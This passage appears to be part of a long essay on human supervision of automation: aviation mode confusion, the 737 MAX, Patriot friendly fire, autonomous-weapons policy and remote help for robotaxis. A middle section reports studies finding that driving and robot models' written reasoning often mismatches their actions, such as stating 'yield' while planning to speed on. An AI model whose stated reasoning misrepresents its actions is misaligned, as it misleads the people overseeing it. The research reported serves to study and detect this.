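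Pulling back the levers switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend faster. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The aircraft became too slow and crashed on landing, killing three people.

The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a slide presentation, adds that the pilot did not call out the first mode change. The second pilot was then about to set the flaps, which may have distracted him from the mode display.

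Even if the pilots had seen the word HOLD, they might not have understood what it meant. FlightGlobal reports that a US government test pilot told investigators he "did not understand this feature either", after flying a Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle. The head of training at a large airline that flew the 777 doubted that many crews knew the autothrottle would not "wake up" in this combination of modes. The Christian Science Monitor's report *NTSB* says the board blamed the pilots' mismanagement of the flight, but also the complexity of the autothrottle and Boeing's unclear training materials.

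A pilot with mode confusion may not know which mode is on, or may know its name but not what it does. A display that read "autothrottle is not controlling speed" would help in both cases, but only if the pilot looked at it.

Drivers can also change modes by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver describes how hard it can be to prove that his or her hands are on the wheel without switching off Tesla's Autopilot. Twisting the wheel too hard turns off the automated steering. The safety check can therefore lead a driver who misses the change to think that the car is still steering.

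### Showing a machine's plans and doubts

Designers have tried to prevent such misunderstandings by displaying more of what the machine is doing, which they call transparency. Much of the research concerns military operators who direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that proposes plans. One influential model applies Endsley's levels to the agent, so the display shows what the agent proposes, then its reasons, then the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that outcome is.

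Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people play the role of such an operator to study how the amount of information affected their performance, trust and workload. Chen, who worked on that experiment, continued the research with Barnes and other colleagues. They report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that adding uncertainty to the display did not increase operators' trust any further, and that transparency can bring benefits without increasing workload. But in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface based on the same model, operators seemed to find the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better.

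These operators had time to read a screen and compare plans. Drivers have much less time, and the results from studies of cars are more mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, bars showing the car's uncertainty led people to take control sooner and trust the automation less. In another, a simple face-like symbol of uncertainty increased situation awareness and trust. Showing the car's planned path also increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental workload.

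Whether more trust is good depends on how well the car drives. For the Volvo drivers who waited for the car to avoid a rubbish bag, the bars that lowered trust would probably have been better than the symbol that raised it. Neither display would have helped if the car had not detected the bag.

Displays can also help people who work near robots, though the gain may be small. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) tested a robot whose artificial eyes showed what it was attending to. The 33 participants had to say "stop" when they saw the robot make a mistake. They took 9.5 seconds on average with these eyes and 10.3 with plain ones. That 0.8-second difference could matter beside a fast arm, but individual times varied by much more.

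The order in which a robot presents its plan also affects how soon people can tell what it is trying to do. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people guessed a warehouse robot's goal from a written list of its steps. They needed almost the whole list with one ordering, about half with another, and even less with an order chosen to be informative. This improvement did not require the robot to display anything extra.

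Most displays don't show what the robot can't see. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) notes that earlier systems overlaid a robot's planned movements and reach on the user's view of the room, but did not directly address how people understand the limits of its vision. Those limits matter more than the planned path when a pallet hides a worker from the robot.

Explanations can also persuade people of things that are false. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested people who received advice from an AI system, in most conditions with an explanation. When people had first chosen the right answer and the AI recommended a wrong one, those without experience of AI switched 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those with experience. Written explanations and bar charts were good at persuading inexperienced people to accept correct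 advice, which suggests that a clear explanation of a wrong answer could also be persuasive. The study tested on-screen advice and did not involve supervising a vehicle.

Explanations can also make people trust a machine too little. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that people lost confidence in a car's driving when its explanations contained errors, although it drove just as well as before. People seem to treat an explanation as evidence of how good the machine is, but it is good evidence only if it reflects how the machine chooses its actions.

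### What a learned controller can display

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules for the 777's autothrottle, so a display could show which rule was in use. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements. End-to-end driving networks turn camera images into a path for the car. Nobody wrote the rules inside these networks, so a display cannot simply show which one is in use.

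Developers can still show the path that the network has planned. This is the most dependable display because the car or arm is set to follow that path until the network replaces it. But the display doesn't show why the network planned that path. If the path passes close to a cyclist, the network may have detected the cyclist and calculated that there was enough room, or it may not have detected the cyclist.

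Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined how well this text matches what a driving model does. The model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre such as "yield" and then plans a path. They used Google's Gemini to check five links in this chain on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

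| How they trained the model | All five links consistent | Path matches the named manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating annotated examples | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Also rewarding accurate paths | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Also rewarding accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 82.5% |

Even after training for consistency, about one in six planned paths did not match the named manoeuvre. Gemini may have misjudged some of these, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. The training also made the planned paths about 4 per cent less accurate on average than training that rewarded accuracy alone.

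A mismatch between a model's text and its planned path is most dangerous when the text sounds reassuring. Foutter and colleagues edited a falling cyclist into one scene. The model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5, a publicly available driving model, wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing. A supervisor who read either text would have had a reason to wait, as the Volvo drivers did.

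The test covered 66 scenes with added hazards. The text and path from the model trained for consistency were both correct and matched each other in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. That is about five scenes against three, too few to establish that one model is better. Neither model had trained on AI-generated images, which may have lowered both scores.

Even perfectly consistent text might not describe how the network chose its action. Foutter and colleagues note that a model could compute its path separately and produce a plausible account alongside it. Researchers can test for this by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that did this with a robot model. The model's actions depended on the objects named in the text, but not on the order of the steps or on spatial terms.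 If such a robot displays "put the cup to the left of the plate", an operator has some reason to expect it to pick up the cup, but much less reason to expect it to put the cup on the left.

Speed makes the problem worse. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested a robot model that reasoned and acted at different rates, so that the robot could act without waiting for its written reasoning. Its actions then generally depended less on the reasoning, probably because the text had fallen behind events. An operator reading that text would be reading about a moment that had already passed.

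*Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking, while the robot is running, whether its planned actions fit its written plan. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead uses patterns in the network's internal activity to detect and name failures. This method doesn't rely on the robot's written plan, but an operator would still have to understand the name and act in time.

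### Can people predict when a robot will fail?

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested whether information about a robot's performance helps ordinary people predict its failures. In an online study, 101 people considered 16 real tasks, most of them kitchen chores, and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. Before the video, they might see the robot's estimate of its success rate, a description of its most likely failure, the same two facts about a similar task, or nothing.

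Only the robot's estimate of its own success rate improved people's predictions of whether it would succeed. People who saw the estimate were right 61.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success, since the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average. The score may understate people's ability, because the researchers inferred the predictions from a question about confidence and counted a neutral answer as predicting failure. But the estimates were unrealistically accurate, because the researchers took them from the robots' measured results.

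When participants were most confident that a robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent.

Descriptions of likely failures did not improve the predictions, although most participants found them useful. The descriptions may help in a way this test could not measure. A person who knows that the robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it, even if she can't predict whether the robot will drop it.

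People supervising a robot tend to wait until it is visibly in trouble before they intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They usually intervened once its progress had stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own choice only 52 to 70 per cent of the time. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices also relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. One operator with intermediate expertise gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself.

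Waiting is reasonable when a slow robot is stuck against a wall. But a robot that picks up the wrong bottle, or swings its arm towards a worker it hasn't detected, may move smoothly until it does harm, without ever showing the sign these supervisors relied on.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes showing people a robot's mistakes during training and asking them to explain what they expect it to do. This would give them experience of failure before they need it. The classroom sessions at Volvo mostly lacked this. But seeing a single mistake may not be enough. In the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, and 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the bag.

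## Does the supervisor have the power to stop the machine?

A supervisor who sees and understands a danger still needs three kinds of authority to stop the machine. Technical authority means that the control works and the machine responds to it. Installing a stop button provides this kind at most. Organisational authority means that she may use the control without asking permission or fearing punishment. Practical authority means that she can realistically refuse to let the machine continue, given how quickly she must decide, what she has been trained to do and what the machine does if she does nothing.

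### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, although the pilots had switches that could turn off the system at fault. That system followed a fixed rule written by engineers and did not learn or recognise anything. But the pilots, like the supervisor of a learned system, had to notice its error, work out the cause and intervene in time.

Boeing called the system MCAS, for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose further when it was already high, so MCAS pushed the nose back down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches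 on their control wheels. MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees too high, so the condition that triggered MCAS persisted. Over the last six minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

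Two cutout switches beside the pilots would have disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After the crew had countered the stabiliser's movements several times, the captain used the switches to turn the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

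The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, also appear to have used the cutout switches, but crashed anyway. The switches disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser along with MCAS, so the crew could not use the motor to undo what MCAS had done while keeping MCAS off. With the stabiliser still pushing the nose down, they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

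The pilots were left with a hand-turned wheel to move the stabiliser. The force of the air on the stabiliser rises roughly with the square of the speed. Pulling on the column adds to the load, because it raises the elevator, the hinged surface at the stabiliser's rear edge. The aircraft was flying very fast, and Ethiopia's preliminary accident report records the first officer saying that manual trim was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric corrections, so somebody had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

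### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

When Boeing assessed the risk, it assumed, as US certification guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and take "immediate action" to correct it. On Flight 302, the first movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended, and corrected only part of it.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that caused the movement in the accidents. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The accident crews also had a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. None of the three crews, including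 the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had classed the MCAS failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond promptly. The class determines how strictly a manufacturer must guard against a failure, so this optimistic assumption also weakened the case for making MCAS safer.

### Robotaxi monitors in the passenger seat

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee it called a safety monitor in each car. On city streets, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, which has no steering wheel or pedals, but could use touchscreen buttons to make the car pull over or stop in its lane. Monitors often kept a hand on the button that opens the door, which observers suspected Tesla had turned into an emergency stop.

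| Service | Where the monitor sat | What the monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Austin city streets, from June 2025 | Front passenger seat | Tell the car to stop or pull over |
| San Francisco Bay Area, from July 2025 | Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| Austin trips using motorways, from September 2025 | Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| Some Austin trips, from January 2026 | No monitor in the car | Nothing from inside the car |

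Stopping is enough for some errors but not others. In a passenger's video from the first days of the Austin service, a car headed for a parking space that a delivery van was reversing into, and the monitor stopped the car using the touchscreen. In another early video, a car drove briefly on the wrong side of the road after abandoning a left turn. Stopping that car would have left it facing oncoming traffic, so someone needed to steer it back.

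A monitor in the passenger seat therefore has less technical authority than the driver of an ordinary car with partial automation. However, a monitor without a wheel cannot steer suddenly into another vehicle. That may be a reasonable trade at low speed on a quiet street, but a monitor needs the wheel on a motorway, where a stationary car is a serious hazard. Tesla also has staff who can drive the cars remotely, and this remote driving has caused crashes too.

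### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system as an Army psychologist. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated lower, in crowded airspace where it could more easily mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision to fire. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but relied on it more after the 1991 Gulf War, in which ballistic missiles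 came too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for identifying such missiles covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft also did not answer an electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the airmen.

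The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, far longer than a driver gets, but they had little information to work with. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of identification codes. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

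British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them. They had the technical power to hold fire but very little practical authority to do so, because waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that the display was wrong, and they had almost no other information to go on.

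### A second look that failed

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check the system's decisions. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The system should then have needed a person's approval to fire, instead of firing unless someone vetoed it.

Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries, ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so changing the launchers' status, which was meant to be a safeguard, caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the false missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. In a form of mode confusion,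 the director had either not known or forgotten that making a launcher ready would let it fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the mismatch between Patriot's design and this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Its two mistaken engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When real targets are this rare, even a very low error rate means that a substantial share of alarms are false, which crews trained to trust the system had no reason to expect.

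The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that a 2003 Army briefing had already recommended operating Patriot manually. Manual operation might have saved the F-18, because the order to get ready would not have fired a missile. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because by the British account the crew launched that missile themselves. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen more than they needed additional controls.

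Hawley is more pessimistic than the board. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

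### Is a veto within seconds human judgment?

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. A display that met these requirements might have shown the tactical director that "ready" meant "fire".

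The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon lets a person intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the official meant that an operator approves each engagement, the statement does not match the directive's text.

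Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against objects such as incoming missiles in "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, too many weapons arrive at once for people to handle individually. The exemption makes military sense because the people being defended could die if the response is slow. But these attacks also give an operator the least time to use her veto.

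Supporters of the policy can answer that people exercise judgment earlier. A commander may decide to activate a defence only around one base, for one night, after closing the surrounding airspace to friendly aircraft. The directive allows for this by requiring senior reviewers to consider human judgment in the weapon's planning as well as its use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new directive had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version.

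A decision made in advance can involve real judgment, and often better judgment than one made under attack, but it covers only the situations that the commander foresaw. In 2003, planners wrote the procedures for returning aircraft without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account. A last-second veto can make up for such an oversight only if the operator has some independent way to recognise a friendly aircraft. If she has only the symbol that the software generated, she is judging whether to trust the software, which is hardly judgment over the use of force. The directive's definition also fits a long barrage better than a single mistake, because the first bad shot may do unacceptable damage before the operator can stop the weapon.

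The policy is in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that a Senate committee finished in June. It would require a means of intervening or ending an engagement, a fail-safe route to manual control and adequate monitoring data for operators. These requirements are more specific than "appropriate", but the article mentions no minimum time for the operator to decide. At a hearing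 in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

### Who dares to stop the work

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile that hit the F-18. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. In the Tornado case, US Central Command found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If superiors have treated hesitation as the mistake, punishing people afterwards for failing to stop a machine does little to give them organisational authority.

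Operators often do not use even a clear right to stop. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, reported in 2017 that pilots went around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. The foundation's research found reasons other than fear of punishment. Pilots who continued often saw little risk in doing so, and managers did little to enforce the rule. Most of these landings also end safely, so pilots learn that they were right to continue.

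In some workplaces, fear plays a part in whether people use their authority to stop work. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Its owner, Transocean, had a policy that anyone could stop unsafe work. In a survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46 per cent said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the US national commission that investigated the disaster. The question was about reporting rather than stopping, but someone afraid to report a danger is unlikely to halt an expensive operation because of it.

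Production targets make a supervisor more reluctant to stop because she pays for every false alarm. The evidence threshold for reporting a rare signal, (1 − *p*)/*p* when a fraction *p* of events are real, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a needless stop costs *c* and a missed hazard costs *h*, the threshold for stopping the machine becomes:

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *c*/*h*

If one event in 10,000 is a hazard and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 10. If a target or bonus makes each stop ten times as bad for her, the threshold rises to about 100, so she waits for evidence ten times as strong even though the danger from the machine is unchanged. These numbers are invented, and neither the airline figure nor the rig survey measures the effect of targets separately. But an employer who counts stops against the supervisor should expect fewer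 stops, including fewer necessary ones.

In Toyota's car factories, workers can report a possible problem without immediately stopping the line. A worker pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. This method suits a slow assembly line, but someone watching a fast robot has to be able to stop it before discussing the problem.

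### When the machine was right

A person with full authority over a machine can also use that authority to make things worse. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS is also conventional automation, and it advises pilots without taking control.

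A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, noticed late that two planes were on a collision course and told the Russian crew of one to descend. Seconds later, their automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb. They followed the controller and kept descending. The DHL crew of the other plane also descended, as their own TCAS had told them to, and the planes collided a little over half a minute later. All 71 people on board died.

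The Russian crew had conflicting instructions, and the rules of the time were not clear enough about which took priority. The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. If the Russian pilots had followed their TCAS instruction, the two aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other.

Air defence carries the same risk. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little may not give it enough freedom during a saturation attack, and may be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements with real ballistic missiles, and probably in the ninth. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but crews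 often have too little time to ask for authorisation when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot at.

More authority therefore helps only if the supervisor is likely to know better than the machine when she has to act. The people who corrected a simulated robot in *Q-OIL* often did not know better. After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft.

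## Can one person supervise many vehicles from a distance?

One person can support dozens of vehicles from a distance if each one drives safely by itself and can wait somewhere safe for an answer. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 43 cars for every remote worker on duty in February 2026. These workers answer requests that cars send when their software can't confidently choose what to do. They don't watch the cars continuously, and they can't brake for a child who runs into the road a second ahead. The arrangement failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when too many cars needed answers during a power cut, and in Austin three weeks later, when a worker gave a car the wrong answer.

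### Advice and control

Remote assistants only advise a vehicle, while remote drivers control it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which they used. Only Tesla said its staff sometimes drive cars remotely.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and software passes it to a free agent with the right certification. The agent answers, then waits for the next request, probably from a different car. Requests range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

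Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens remotely supervising Aurora's driverless lorries to the work of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo agent has to work out each situation afresh.

Tesla's staff also give advice, and can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may drive it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour.

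Neither remote assistance nor remote driving can prevent a crash that is one second away. Suppose a child steps out in front of a robotaxi. A remote assistant will not know unless the car sends a request, and Waymo says in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average and are not designed to help avoid collisions. A remote driver who was already watching the car would respond sooner, but still too late. If the video and her command each take 0.15 seconds to travel, and she reacts in 1.14 seconds, like the average test driver in a car, the brakes come on after 1.44 seconds, when the car has already hit the child.

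Remote help is therefore for problems that can wait. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, sets out what has to go right. The car must recognise a situation its training did not prepare it for, and reduce the danger while it waits. It needs a reliable connection to get its request through. A skilled person must then be free, understand the situation, and either have the authority to act or pass the problem to someone who does. Each of the failures described below occurred at a different one of these steps.

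### What the companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, summarises the answers from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

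The companies had reasons besides secrecy for refusing. May Mobility wrote that no standard exists for counting these sessions, so the numbers would not be comparable. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers, so a simple count would exaggerate how much they depend on people. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which would largely avoid the problem.

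According to Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026, because the software had become better at changing lanes and driving around things. This is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help overall, since the share involving obstacles would also fall if other kinds of request increased.

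Most of the companies did disclose their latency. The table uses their figures to show how far a vehicle travels before a picture reaches the remote worker or a message reaches the vehicle.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 1.4 to 1.9 metres | 3.3 to 4.7 metres |
| Waymo, US staff, median | 150 milliseconds | 2.1 metres | 5.0 metres |
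| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 2.8 metres | 6.7 metres |
| Waymo, overseas staff, median | 250 milliseconds | 3.5 metres | 8.3 metres |
| Motional, from car to agent | 300 milliseconds | 4.2 metres | 10.0 metres |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 milliseconds | 4.6 metres | 11.1 metres |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 milliseconds | 6.9 metres | 16.7 metres |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. Tesla's omission matters more because a remote driver faces the delay twice, once while the picture travels to her and again while her command travels back. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

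A quarter-second delay probably makes little difference to most advice. If a lorry has blocked a lane for ten minutes, a slightly old picture of it is as good as a live one. Delay matters when the scene is changing, for example if an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter. The companies reply that the car remains responsible for driving and can reject bad advice. Waymo published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because it has detected an approaching cyclist. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the agent's picture was out of date.

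If the connection fails altogether, the companies say the car will find a safe place to stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach such a place without help. The objection has some merit, since a car that needs advice to get past an obstacle may also need advice to pull over.

Markey also criticised Waymo for employing about half its remote agents in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. The extra tenth of a second of latency is a weak objection when the agents only give advice. The foreign licence is a stronger objection, because some of the questions the agents answer are about traffic law. But neither Markey's report nor the letters compare the accuracy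 of the agents in the Philippines with that of the others, and this comparison is needed to judge the arrangement.

### How many cars can one agent support?

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. This is only an average, because all the agents share all the cars and some cars are parked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that 2,895 cars made up nearly three-quarters of the fleet by November, which implies that it had grown to about 4,000. Waymo may have hired more agents too.

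Whether 43 is too many depends on how often the cars need help and how long it takes. In 2003, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for this, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten robots, because the other nine can work while she helps one.

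The formula also gives the neglect time, or how long each car must drive between requests, needed for one agent to support a given number of cars. If a request occupies a Waymo agent for 30 seconds (an invented figure), one agent can support 43 cars only if each drives for 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes, between requests. If each car needed help every five minutes, one agent could support only 11. Better software raises the neglect time, so the same staff can support more cars. A company's ratio of cars to agents is therefore weak evidence about safety unless the company also discloses how often its cars need help.

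Fan-out assumes that the requests arrive one after another, neatly spaced. Real requests bunch together, and some cars have to wait. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that requests arrive independently at random, and that handling times vary randomly around an average. For one agent, the average wait before she starts on a request is:

average wait = average handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

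Here *u* is the share of time she is busy. As *u* approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. The table gives results for 30-second requests, along with results for 70 agents who share a single queue.

| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait for one agent working alone | Average wait for 70 agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
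| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| More requests than they can handle | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Sharing the cars is clearly better than giving each agent 43 of her own, because when one agent is busy, another is usually free. Sharing still helps in Waymo's actual pool, though it works less smoothly than this model because agents need different certificates for different requests.

A shared queue gives little warning before it fails. When agents are busy 80 per cent of the time, cars wait a tenth of a second on average. But if requests rose by just a quarter, the agents would reach their limit, and beyond that the queue would grow for as long as the surge lasted.

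The model also assumes that cars' requests are independent of each other. A power cut violates this assumption, since every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at the same time. Suppose each of 800 cars reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and needs 30 seconds of an agent's attention each time. Fan-out drops to five, so 70 agents can support only 350 cars, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet. The agents can complete 140 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer only once every 5.7 minutes. In that time, the car drives for two minutes, receives half a minute of the agent's attention, and spends the other 3.2 minutes waiting in traffic at the signal.

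### The San Francisco blackout

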